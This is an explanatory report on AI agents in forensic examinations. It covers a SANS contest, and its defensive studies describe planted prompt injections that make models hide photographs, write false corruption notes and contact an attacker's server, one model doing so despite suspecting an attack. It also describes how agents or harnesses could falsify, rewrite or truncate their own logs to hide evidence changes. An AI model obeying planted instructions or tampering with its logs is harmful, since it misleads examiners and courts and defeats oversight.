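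**Camel**, from a team led by Allister Beharry, lets the model write code instead of calling tools one at a time. The code runs in a sandbox and reaches the forensic tools through a typed programming library. The agent can therefore combine tools in ways its developers didn't anticipate. An examiner can trace each finding to the exact script and command that produced it and rerun them.

**FindEvil** investigates Linux systems with 45 typed tools and uses a static check to keep access read-only. Such a check converts source code into a tree of its operations, called an abstract syntax tree, and looks for forbidden ones without running the program. SANS says the build enforces the limit, which suggests that the harness won't build if its code contains an unauthorised write. This could catch a developer's mistake before the tool touches evidence. But a check of the harness's source code wouldn't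 detect a write by the operating system, such as ext4 replaying its journal during a read-only mount, so the evidence still needs protection at device level.

Protocol SIFT++ adds a second agent, the Skeptic, to Lee's original system. The Skeptic reruns the forensic tools and tries to refute the first agent's findings. In one case it withdrew a finding of a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. A judge attributed the false finding to a "symbol artifact", probably an error in the data a memory analysis tool uses to find kernel structures. Rerunning a tool is a good way to catch invented output, but it is less useful against a shared misunderstanding, because a second agent based on the same model may misread the output in the same way.

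SANS highly values these retractions, but a retraction is an improvement only if the original finding was false. An agent that argues against its own findings could also retract a correct one, and SANS gives no count of such cases. The rules required every team to show a self-correction in its video, so each team had a reason to look for a case where its agent fixed its own mistake. The retractions therefore show that the agents can correct themselves, but not how many errors remain uncorrected.

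SANS's accounts differ on which winners come with the SIFT Workstation. The press release says all five are already installed, but at the end it refers to the two that are shipping. SANS's longer account of the contest names those two as Mulder and TRUDI. A laboratory should check which ones are installed on its own copy, especially if it bars agents from workstations that hold evidence.

### Judges' measurements and teams' figures

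SANS publishes several results for the winners, but only some clearly come from a judge's own test.

| Result | Who measured it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mulder found 119 of 143 artefacts | A judge, on a test disk image | The number of false findings |
| TRUDI rejected a false briefing | A judge described the behaviour | How often it would do so again |
| FindEvil had 98.6% recall on 552 attacks | Not stated, probably the team | Precision, and how realistic the attacks were |
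| Protocol SIFT++ refused 14 of 14 destructive attempts | Not stated | Other kinds of attack |
| Protocol SIFT++ had precision and recall of 1.00 on the M57 case | A judge cites it without saying who ran the test | Whether the model already knew the answers |

The judge Luke Pearson's result for Mulder is the most useful accuracy figure because he ran the agent himself. Mulder found 119 of the 143 artefacts, a recall of about 83%. The published comment doesn't say how many false artefacts it also reported. Its F1 score on that image would be 0.91 with no false reports but 0.62 with 119, in which case the examiner would have to check 238 reports to find the 119 correct ones.

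Recall counts the 24 missed artefacts equally, but their importance also depends on what they were. Missing several copies of the same malicious file may not change the conclusion, while missing the one log entry that shows how the intruder got in could leave the network open to another attack.

FindEvil's 98.6% would mean it detected 544 of the 552 attacks. A developer who writes both the tests and the agent can easily make the same assumptions in both, so the figure is weaker evidence than a lower score on someone else's data. Laboratories also can't compare it directly with Mulder's 83%, because the two agents worked on different tasks.

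The perfect score on M57 has a different weakness. The case and its answer key are public, so a language model may have read the key during training. Tests on new evidence, like those in the contest's third round, avoid this problem, but SANS's accounts of the results don't include the recall and precision from that round.

### Whether evidence protection is solved

The SANS Institute calls the winners' safeguards "a solved-problem milestone for the field" because, in nearly every serious entry, the agent couldn't alter the evidence and every finding had to correspond to a real artefact.

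The first property has good support, within limits. Practitioners attacked working agents, which is a much stronger test than reading an architecture diagram. According to the press release, almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation, but SANS doesn't say how many failed or why. FindEvil's developers also found and fixed two flaws in their own guardrails, which shows that limits in code can have bugs even when a team prioritizes security.

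All the attacks SANS lists were attempts to change systems under investigation. SANS doesn't report any tests for harms that leave the evidence unchanged, such as disclosing case data, alerting a suspect or using a password found on a disk. Disclosure matters because, according to the press release, users add an API key for a model, which usually means a hosted one. SANS also doesn't mention attacks that hide instructions for the model in the evidence, which are a different threat from commands injected into a tool.

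The second property mainly prevents fabrication. If a harness records a finding only when it refers to a real file, line or hash, the model can't cite a file that doesn't exist, but it can still misinterpret a real one. If an agent mistook the creation time of the customer list on the employee's laptop for the date someone wrote the list, the finding would satisfy the rule because both the file and the time exist. Running the tool again would return the same time, so it wouldn't reveal the error. SANS's statement that fabrication is "effectively ruled out" may be fair for invented artefacts, but it doesn't cover false conclusions.

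Almost everything known about the contest's results comes from SANS, which also organised it, maintains the SIFT Workstation and employs the creator of Protocol SIFT. SANS chose which judges' comments to publish, and at least two of the judges it quotes teach for SANS or hold a SANS fellowship. The second-place winner belongs to a SANS programme. This does not show that the judging was unfair, and SANS published criticism of its own Protocol SIFT. Because the winners' code is open source, an independent laboratory could repeat the attacks and add the missing tests, starting with a clean disk image and a count of false findings.

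## Experiments with instructions planted in evidence

The judges in SANS's contest tried to make agents alter the systems under investigation, but SANS reports no test in which the evidence contained instructions for the model. Planting such instructions is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its data as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something it later processes, such as an email or a web page.

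Language models are vulnerable to planted instructions because they receive the examiner's question and the suspect's files as one sequence of text and predict what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's NCSC, compares this weakness with an older flaw in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the form's contents separately from their own command, so that the database never treats them as code. Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful but may never eliminate it.

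### Evidence that the suspect wrote

An attacker who targets an AI office assistant has to plant instructions among mostly harmless emails and documents. In forensics, as Breitinger and colleagues point out, the suspect may have written most of the data, and the examiner has to read it closely. The examiner also can't discard a message that looks like an attack, as an email service can, because the message may be evidence. The attacker may also be an accomplice or someone who wants to frame the device's owner.

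The suspect has some disadvantages. He has to plant the text before investigators take the device, usually without knowing which tools they will use, and he can't correct it afterwards. The master image also preserves the attempt, so an examiner who finds the text can show it to a court.

Commercial products reduce the first handicap. A vendor ships the same prompts and workflows to every customer, so someone with a copy of the product can study its weaknesses without access to an investigation, at least until a new version changes the prompts. This also weakens David C's recommendation to watch for failed tool calls as a sign that an attacker is still refining an attack, because the laboratory never sees the failures if the attacker does that work on their own computer.

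### Claims and instructions

Suppose the departing employee leaves a memo on his laptop saying that his manager asked him to take the customer list home. If the memo is false, it could mislead a human examiner as easily as it could mislead a model. Suspects planted false evidence of this kind long before language models existed.

The memo could instead tell any software that reads it to leave the customer list out of its report. An examiner would wonder why the employee had written that and would probably look at the list more carefully, but a model might follow the instruction.

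Breitinger and colleagues distinguish claims from instructions by their effect on the reader. The same sentence can therefore be a claim to the examiner, who checks it, and an instruction to the model, which follows it. Nobody can reliably predict from the text alone whether a given model will treat it as a claim or an instruction.

The distinction matters because most defences look for instructions. DataSentinel, one of the detectors that Breitinger and colleagues review, gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the incoming text diverts the model from it. The false memo about the manager contains no instructions, so it wouldn't set off the alarm. But false claims don't always mislead models. In a 2026 experiment by Thornton, which Breitinger and colleagues also cite, comments stating that program code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of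 eight models reviewing it.

### The perception gap

A forensic program, a model and an examiner can get different content from the same file. An examiner can read a scanned letter, but a program that extracts text from files may get nothing from the scan. A model that depends on that program would then receive none of the letter's text.

Breitinger and colleagues sort manipulations into three categories, depending on the reader. A *visible* manipulation is one the reader notices during ordinary work. A *hidden* one is in an item the reader processes, but nothing in that item alone reveals it. An *unreachable* one is in material the reader cannot examine. A perception gap exists when the same manipulation falls into different categories for different readers.

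The gap sometimes helps the investigation. Many photographs store the coordinates where the camera took them. False coordinates look plausible until someone compares them with the scene in the picture, which examiners rarely do in a routine review. A model that receives both the coordinates and the picture could compare them for every photograph and report the mismatches. But it could also resolve a mismatch without reporting it, and the examiner would then have no reason to check that photograph.

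A more dangerous gap arises when the model receives an instruction that the examiner can't see. Something similar has already happened in court papers. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes a Connecticut case, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, in which the plaintiff's filings contained text, invisible to people but readable by software, that told AI systems to produce only output that favoured him. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, a person, rather than an AI tool or a security system, found the text after noticing something odd about the filing. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) adds that the plaintiff lost his right to file electronically, although the court said that it didn't use AI to review filings. It also reports that lawyers in Brazil addressed an instruction to a court's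 AI system, which flagged and blocked it. Neither attempt is known to have changed a decision, but both show that parties to a dispute will try to plant instructions for AI systems.

Whether the examiner and the model receive different text depends on the laboratory's tools as well as on the file. An examiner who reads the text that Autopsy extracts from a document, rather than the page on screen, gets much the same text as the model. A laboratory can list its common file types and check what the examiner and the model each receive.

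### One agent with three sets of permissions

In an October 2026 study, Breitinger and colleagues tested planted text on Autopsy, a forensic program whose MCP server offers 18 read-only tools. Autopsy introduced the server in version 4.23.0 as a "read-only AI assistant" that can't change the case database. According to the release note, it is up to users and their prompts to make sure the model confirms its findings.

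The researchers built disk images with synthetic evidence and connected Autopsy to gemma-4-12b, a small open model running locally in LM Studio. They assumed that the suspect expected investigators to use an AI agent and that the examiner read the agent's answer without studying the data behind it. The planted notes were ordinary text files that anyone browsing the case could open. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made the intended mistake without giving a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error.

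They reported one live run for each level of permission.

In the run with read-only access, the model denied that the case contained pictures of rhinoceroses. The photographs stood in for incriminating pictures that a suspect would want the agent to overlook. The model's answer cited the planted note, so an examiner who read the whole answer could have opened the two photographs and found the mistake within seconds. The note contained both a false claim and an instruction to disregard the correct label. One run isn't enough to tell which of the two misled the model. The distinction matters because a filter that caught only instructions would leave the false claim in place.

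Autopsy's server gives an agent no way to save notes, so an examiner who wants written findings has to attach a second server. The researchers attached one that could write only to a single directory and its subfolders. After reading the planted text, the model saved a false entry there saying the disk image was badly corrupted and its data unreliable. A suspect couldn't have known where the examiner kept working files, but the model found the folder through its own tool calls.

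Although the folder limit worked as intended, the false entry still ended up among the examiner's records. The examiner could refute it by hashing the image again. But if the defence received the entry without an explanation, it could cast doubt on sound evidence, which was the purpose of the attack.

For the third run, the researchers gave the model access to a server that could fetch web pages. The planted text led the model to contact an address that the researchers controlled. In a real case, the suspect, or an accomplice who was still free, would learn from that request that someone was examining the device. The examiner could not undo the request, and the accomplice could then delete online accounts or destroy other devices.

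The model raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the note was an attack, then made the request anyway. A laboratory therefore can't assume that an agent able to recognise manipulation will refuse to act on it.

The researchers also tried the attacks on other models, without publishing how often each one worked:

| Permission | Outcome in the reported run | Other models on which the attack succeeded |
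|---|---|---|
| Read-only | False conclusion about the pictures | gemma-4-26b, ministral-3-8B |
| Write | False entry about a corrupt image | gemma-4-26b, qwen3.8-27b, gpt-oss-20b |
| Network | Request that could alert the suspect | gemma-4-26b, qwen3.8-27b, gpt-oss-20b |

The boundary between the first two rows may change. Autopsy's *MCP (Claude Desktop) Integration*, the manual page for the server, mentions that a later version may let the AI add a score or label to an item but not remove one. That would protect existing labels, but a misled model could then add a false label to the case database itself, where other examiners might use it to decide which files to open.

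### When the planted text failed

In many of the researchers' other runs, the attack failed because the agent never opened the planted file. This happened on small test images and on full Windows images with many more files. An agent that only lists file names can't be influenced by text inside the files, but it will miss most of the evidence. As agents search more thoroughly, they will read more planted text, so laboratories shouldn't count on this protection lasting.

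Among the models that read the note, some followed it, in some cases citing it as their reason, and others treated it as untrusted. The result also depended on whether the model's "thinking" mode was on. Larger models resisted better. From this, Breitinger and colleagues infer that the attack works only on a narrow range of models, those capable enough to find the note but not capable enough to recognise the deception.

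Single runs on a small local model can't give a success rate. The study shows that the three outcomes are possible on a setup an examiner might use. It doesn't show how likely they are in casework or on the commercial products that police forces buy. Some real setups are also more exposed than the one in the study. Breitinger and colleagues mention harnesses that give the agent a full command line, as Protocol SIFT does. Such an agent can write a file or contact a website without an extra server.

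### Success rates in other tests

Kim, Kim and Min (2026) report attack success rates, which Breitinger and colleagues do not, although for a simpler task. They had GPT-4o, without any tools to call, label messages as normal or suspicious. On 300 synthetic messages without planted instructions, its labels were almost all correct. They then made 9,000 versions with instructions added, and the model gave the label the attacker wanted in 31.3% of them.

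The attack made normal messages look suspicious in 54.1% of attempts, but made suspicious messages look normal in only 8.5%. It would therefore rarely have helped a guilty suspect hide a message, but it could have helped someone frame a phone's owner or overwhelm investigators with false leads.

When the researchers added a prompt telling the model to treat the evidence as untrusted data, the attacker's label appeared in only 0.6% of cases, or about 54 of the 9,000. This makes it less likely that the model had applied the label to some messages because it sensibly judged orders for software to be suspicious in themselves. If it had, many of those labels should have remained under the new prompt.

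GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers report much lower rates for current models. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) already found that success rates for prompt injection were declining. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack in all 129 browser scenarios that the company reported. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.77% for instructions in emails, files or other outside content, and about 0.05% for instructions entered directly in the chat. The higher figure is the relevant one for forensic evidence, which is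 outside content.

These are the companies' own figures, and none of the tests used forensic tools or evidence. Even a low success rate can matter on a large disk. If each planted text had a 3.77% chance of working, independently of the others, an agent that read 20 of them would have about a 54% chance of following at least one. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a model that resists one text will probably resist similar ones.

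Other 2026 demonstrations, including Black Hat Asia's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* and Pandey and Bhujang's *Poisoning the Watchtower*, deal with similar attacks on models that read logs and other routine forensic records.

### Defences that protect the workstation

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. He passes on the rule that a model processing someone's information should have no more privileges than that person. For a forensic agent, that person is the suspect, and no laboratory would let a suspect write to its case folder or use its network. The agent needs more access than this to be useful, but before attaching each tool, an examiner can ask whether the laboratory would let the suspect use it.

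Isolating the agent from the network follows the rule exactly and would have stopped the outbound signal regardless of the model's output. Breitinger and colleagues consider such isolation common and straightforward.

The confined write tool they propose building into Autopsy's server would be less effective against the second attack. The false entry was a short file in a folder the agent was allowed to use, so the tool might have accepted it. A laboratory could reduce the remaining harm by keeping the agent's notes separate from the examiner's and marking every entry as unverified, so nobody mistakes a planted statement for the result of an integrity check.

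As another safeguard, LM Studio asks the examiner by default to approve every tool call. The write and network attacks both needed this approval. But the program has a single button that allows all tools, and examiners who face many requests may well press it.

### Defences that protect the conclusion

Restricting what an agent can do doesn't stop a false note from misleading it. Breitinger and colleagues tested only one of the defences they propose. They gave two models the photographs as well as the text, and one of the models corrected its answer. This defence works only when the case contains something that shows the text is false. If a forged chat described a meeting that nobody photographed, the model would have nothing to compare it with.

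A laboratory can also test its setup before an examination by placing a known, harmless instruction in sample data and seeing whether the agent follows it. The test has to cover the exact combination of model, client program, prompt and servers, because changing any of them can alter the result. If the agent follows the instruction, the setup is vulnerable, but an agent that ignores one instruction may still follow another. Breitinger and colleagues suggest running such tests continuously.

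The easiest defence is to mark the evidence as untrusted data. The examiner can do this with a sentence in the prompt, but Breitinger and colleagues found that its effect varied. They consider it safer for the client program to wrap every tool result in markers that separate it from the examiner's instructions, and cite work by Hines and colleagues in which this kind of marking cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. The closest forensic evidence is the result from Kim and colleagues, which is encouraging because their defence was only a prompt and didn't reduce accuracy on clean messages.

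Marking is still a request that the model may fail to follow. An attacker who knows a fixed set of markers may be able to imitate them, especially in a commercial product that uses the same markers for every customer. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder, but he warns against products that claim to stop them. He is also sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In forensics, such a filter could also remove a passage that the examiner needs to see, so it would be better to flag the passage and show it to the examiner.

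None of this would catch a well-made false claim. To catch one, an examiner needs a source the suspect couldn't write to. In the laptop case, the company's file server may have its own record of who copied the customer list and when. If that record contradicts a memo on the laptop, the examiner can trust the server's record over the memo, provided the employee had no administrator rights on the server.

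## Studies of the logs agents leave

An examiner who doubts an agent's finding needs a log that shows how the agent reached it. A list of commands is not enough, because it doesn't show what the model had read when it chose them. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a practitioner's article from May 2026, recommends keeping the following from the start:

- every prompt and reply in full, with the model version
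- each tool's name, parameters and returned data
- retries and failures
- the identity and permissions behind each action

Forensic work also needs hashes of the evidence image and of each output, and a link from every finding to its source.

### One complete entry

This invented entry records one tool call on the departing employee's laptop, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "entry": 47,
  "time": "2026-06-03T10:42:07Z",
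  "account": "agent-01",
  "model": {"name": "gemma-4-12b", "file_sha256": "7be0...41"},
  "harness_version": "2.3.0",
  "context": {"file": "context/0047.json", "sha256": "c19d...8a"},
  "call_id": "call-31",
  "tool": "istat, The Sleuth Kit 4.12.1",
  "parameters": {"image": "laptop-copy.dd", "image_sha256": "52fa...e0",
                 "offset": 239616, "file_number": 48213, "timezone": "UTC"},
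  "attempt": 2,
  "retry_of": 46,
  "exit_code": 0,
  "error": null,
  "duration_ms": 310,
  "output": {"file": "output/0047.txt", "sha256": "a6d3...5c"},
  "approval": "not required: read-only tool",
  "previous_hash": "90be...17",
  "hash": "f24c...b3"
}
```

The agent asked for the dates of the customer list. Its first attempt, entry 46, gave the wrong starting position for the partition and failed. The log keeps that entry, so a second examiner can see that the agent corrected the position and didn't switch to a different file. The context file holds everything the model received before the call, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and earlier outputs. It also records settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. Context files contain case data, so the log needs the same protection as the evidence.

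The agent records the finding later, in a separate entry. In entry 52, for example, it might write that the list reached the laptop on 9 May and cite a line in the output of entry 47. An examiner who opens that output will find a creation time of 9 May and a modification time of 2 May, but nothing about who copied the file.

If a call needs approval, its log entry should identify who approved it and the exact parameters they approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates why with an invented case. A company requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment before its agent sends an email. The agent's chat window logs a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval for it. The confirmation shows only that someone using the account clicked a button. In a laboratory, a bare "approved" in the harness's log could equally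 refer to an earlier version of the command.

### Traces of OpenClaw and Claude Code

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs tools in the same kind of loop as a forensic agent. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a Linux virtual machine and gave it a series of tasks. They took a disk image after each task and compared successive images to see which files had changed.

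The session transcript was the richest source. It gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it beside the result, with the output, the time and an error flag. For shell commands, it may add the exit code and duration. That covers much of the sample entry, but OpenClaw doesn't store the full context. It assembles the context from the conversation, its instructions and memory files, all of which may change before an examiner arrives. The transcript preserves some old versions of these files because it includes what the agent read and wrote. It doesn't include edits the user made outside the agent.

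OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, which record when each tool call started and ended. A call that appears in these logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours each time it starts, so an examiner should copy them before restarting it. The comparison is also only as reliable as OpenClaw, since the same program writes both records.

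Protocol SIFT uses Claude Code, which by default keeps transcripts in the user's home folder. According to *Lab Notes*, a practitioner's blog post, the transcripts contain the time, exact command, full output and working directory. One simple request in the blogger's lab led to 97 commands, few of which a user would have watched as they ran.

Only ordinary file permissions protect the transcripts from tampering. An agent with command-line access normally runs under the account that owns them, so it could edit its own transcript even without root. The blogger advises sending the logs to a protected destination and setting an alert that triggers if they are deleted. The blogger also calls the transcript a full record of every action, but doesn't describe checking it against an independent record.

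### Traces of local model software

A laboratory that runs its model locally can't ask a provider for a second copy of the prompts. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested what three popular programs leave behind. He entered ten prompts in each program on Windows and Linux, shut the machine down and searched its disk.

| Program | Recovered from disk | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
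| LM Studio | All prompts and replies, with times, model and settings | Nothing from the test |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at its command line | Replies |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started it | Everything typed in interactive mode |

These results come from prompts that a person typed, but a harness sends its prompts through a programming interface. Ollama's history file omits these prompts. Murtuza reports that LM Studio keeps them in a separate folder, but his recovery test didn't cover that folder. LM Studio can also display the exact formatted text the model receives, which may differ from what the user entered, but it saves this text only if someone redirects the display to a file. A laboratory should therefore have the harness save each prompt as it sends it.

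Local software makes it easier to identify the model. Ollama keeps a list of SHA-256 hashes for the parts of each model, so an examiner can later prove which version was installed. With a hosted model, the examiner can record only the name and version that the provider reports.

### A hash chain with three entries

Many designs protect a log with a hash chain, including the agents that won SANS's contest. The formula is:

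hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. A short log of the laptop case might contain:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The agent lists the files in the employee's folder | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| e₂ | The agent reads the list's creation time, 9 May | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
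| e₃ | The agent records its finding | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |

Suppose someone changes "9 May" to "2 May" in the second entry. A program that verifies the log recalculates the second hash and gets h₂′, which doesn't match the stored h₂. If the forger replaces h₂ with h₂′, the second entry passes, but the third fails because H(h₂′ ‖ e₃) is not h₃.

The forger can fix that too, because the hash function is public and all its inputs are in the file. Anyone who can write to the file can calculate a new h₃ and every later hash. An agent with root could do this in moments, even for a long log. The new chain is valid, and an examiner who has only the file can't distinguish it from the original.

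Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the agent deletes e₃ and h₃, the remaining two entries still verify, because the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain itself. The shortened log looks like one from a session that ended earlier, so an agent could hide a write to the evidence if the write was the last thing it did. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe both weaknesses in the log of their own software, which screens plans for genome editing.

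### Keys and copies outside the agent's reach

One remedy is to include a secret key in each hash, as Valhuntir's verification ledger does. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of such a chain on logs with ten entries. Verification caught all 500 forgeries, 100 of each of five kinds: a changed field, a deleted middle entry, two swapped entries, an inserted random hash, and an entry forged together with the link to it. This result is expected when the forger doesn't have the key. The test did not include cutting off the end of the log.

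The protection depends on where the key is kept. Ali and colleagues discuss this for a different record, the signed "passport" that their software issues with its decision on a plan. In the released version, the signing key is in the same process as the screening program. They advise anyone who deploys it to move the key to a hardware security module or a managed secret store, and to have a separate service do the signing. The key for an agent's log needs similar separation. If the agent has an ordinary account, a separate process on the same workstation is enough. Root can generally read another process's memory, so the key needs to be on another machine or in dedicated hardware if the agent has root.

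Ali and colleagues also want passport verifiers to be unable to sign passports, and the same rule would suit a log. With a shared secret key, anyone who can check a hash can also make one. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so the laboratory could give the defence the public key without enabling it to forge the log.

To detect entries cut from the end of the log, the harness can regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to another machine. If that machine has received "3 entries, h₃" and the log now has two, someone has removed one. This also detects a rewritten chain, because its last hash is no longer h₃. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests keeping these values in storage that doesn't allow changes or in a public transparency log. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a timestamp from an outside service, which shows that a record existed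 by a certain time. An agent can still alter whatever it has logged since the last hash was sent, so a harness that sends one every ten minutes leaves up to ten minutes of entries exposed.

A copied hash can prove that someone has changed the log, but it can't restore missing entries. To make that possible, the laboratory has to send the entries themselves to a server where the agent's account can add records but not change or delete them. This server should be inside the laboratory because the log contains case data. The laboratory can send the hashes outside because they don't reveal the contents of a long log.

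Retention rules may require the laboratory to delete personal data from the log. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the chain covers a hash of each item's content, not the encrypted content. The laboratory can therefore erase the content and still verify the chain, but nobody can then repeat the analysis from the log.

### Entries that the harness never wrote

All these measures protect entries after the harness has written them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents another tamper-evident log and states that it doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

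Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain detects a false log written by the harness itself. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and altered aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Gaps also occur without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects them and prompts the model to send one, but it doesn't save the model's reply or the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the list of executed commands can still be correct. But if a rejected call was an attempt to change the evidence, the examiner wouldn't learn of it.

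Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16. No person checked this result, so a laboratory should inspect its own harness before assuming the result applies to it.

Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 logs and tested whether three models could tell the altered logs from the originals. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

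### Comparison with an independent record

The researchers then kept a second record outside the harness. A proxy, a program through which all traffic to the model had to pass, saved every request and reply. A separate monitor logged each process that started and each file that changed. Another program compared this record with the harness's log, classing anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invented or changed entry.

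The researchers fixed the comparison rules in advance for 84 runs, and on those runs this method found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set, with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the same check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the harnesses in that set never send a run's last tool output back to the model. A laboratory would therefore need to tune the rules to its own harness on practice cases before using them on real ones.

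The process monitor detected a kind of deception that the proxy couldn't. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failing software test's result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The proxy recorded the false result that the harness sent. The monitor had the test program's exit code, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. But an exit code shows only whether a program reported success. If a harness changed "9 May" to "2 May" in the output of a successful command, the monitor wouldn't detect the change, although rerunning the command would reveal it. The runs were also coding tasks of at most seven minutes, much shorter than most forensic examinations.

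On a forensic workstation, the Linux audit system, auditd, can supply part of the second record by logging which programs run and which files they open. An agent with root could switch auditd off or edit its logs, so the laboratory should also send them to another machine. The laboratory still needs to hash the image again, because the logs wouldn't show every change to the evidence. For example, when ext4 replays its journal during a mount, the kernel writes the changes, and the log may show only an ordinary mount command.

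*AgentDFIR*, a small open-source project, compares agent transcripts with records from auditd and similar sources. It labels an action "reported" if it appears only in the model's text, "observed" if the transcript contains a tool call for it, "corroborated" if an independent record confirms it, and "contradicted" if other records show that it didn't happen. An action's absence from the audit record justifies the "contradicted" label only if the record is complete for that period.

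Zhao explains the same asymmetry with a mathematical argument. One authentic record of a write disproves the claim that an agent never changed the evidence. To support the claim, an examiner needs records that would have shown any such write. If the agent could have changed the evidence without leaving a trace in any independent record, the same records would exist whether or not it did, so the examiner can't tell from them whether the claim is true. The examiner should then report that the question is undecided and name the missing record.

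In another of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. Either the agent or a person using the account may have sent the fourth. A laboratory that gives the agent its own account avoids that uncertainty.

### Correct answers without evidence

A complete log can fail to support a finding if nothing links the two. Agents often cite their sources by short labels, such as "in-3", that have meaning only within one run. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (October 2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues tested how language models handle such citations when reconstructing what an agent did.

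The study used 64 saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing attacks on agents. In one run, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited "in-3" as the basis for the payment. A second model, the reader, then had to determine which earlier records contained the account number and which of those the agent had cited. The readers were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

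In one version of the test, the reader received the tool log and the agent's explanation but no table matching labels to records. The bill was a plausible meaning of "in-3", but nothing in the material established it, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Another version added the table. The difference mattered in 28 of the 64 cases:

| Reader | Table supplied | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were true |
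|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

(Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong without asserting anything unsupported.)

Without the table, Sonnet found every place where the values appeared, in all 64 cases. But it answered the citation question in 26 of the 28 cases where it should have declined, and 22 of those answers were correct guesses. A test that compared only the answers with the truth would have counted those 22 as successes. An examiner with the same material couldn't have told the 22 correct answers from the four wrong ones.

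The guesses probably came from context. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, Sonnet still gave 26 unsupported answers, 20 of them true, so it can't have relied mainly on the numbering. Often the reader could choose a record that contained the right value. This stops working when an agent cites one document and the value also appears in another, which is common in a mailbox full of forwarded messages.

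A short conventional program that matched the text and looked up the labels answered correctly in every case, with or without the table, and declined to answer when it should have. A harness could run the same check on each finding before it enters the report. The examiner would still have to judge what the value means.

Yun and colleagues deliberately removed the tables, so their figures don't show how often real logs lack them. Their cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Even so, a laboratory that exports part of a log for the defence should include the table or, better, use identifiers that stay unique throughout the case, as the entry numbers in the laptop example do.

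### Replaying, rerunning and explaining

People who want an agent's work to be reproducible may want to repeat its commands, run the agent again, or learn why it acted as it did.

**Replaying** means running the recorded commands again on the same image with the same tool versions. It requires no model, and the examiner can compare each output's hash with the one in the log. If a tool prints the current time, the hashes will differ even though the results agree, so the examiner has to compare the text. A successful replay shows that the tool really produced the recorded output. On a live machine a replay usually isn't possible. (The replay function in *AgentDFIR* is something else again, since it steps through a stored session.)

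**Rerunning** means giving the agent the original request and letting it choose its commands again. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control, yet the same request for a reminder sometimes led OpenClaw to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a file of recurring tasks. They attribute the variation to randomness in the model's output, small differences in the context and changing responses from outside services. A forensic agent that works offline on a fixed image avoids the changing responses, but the other two causes remain.

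A second run that reaches the same conclusion is weak support for it, since the model may repeat its mistake. A different conclusion shows the examiner that the result is unstable, but not which version is right. Several reruns can therefore measure an agent's consistency, but checking a particular finding requires a replay and a look at the evidence.

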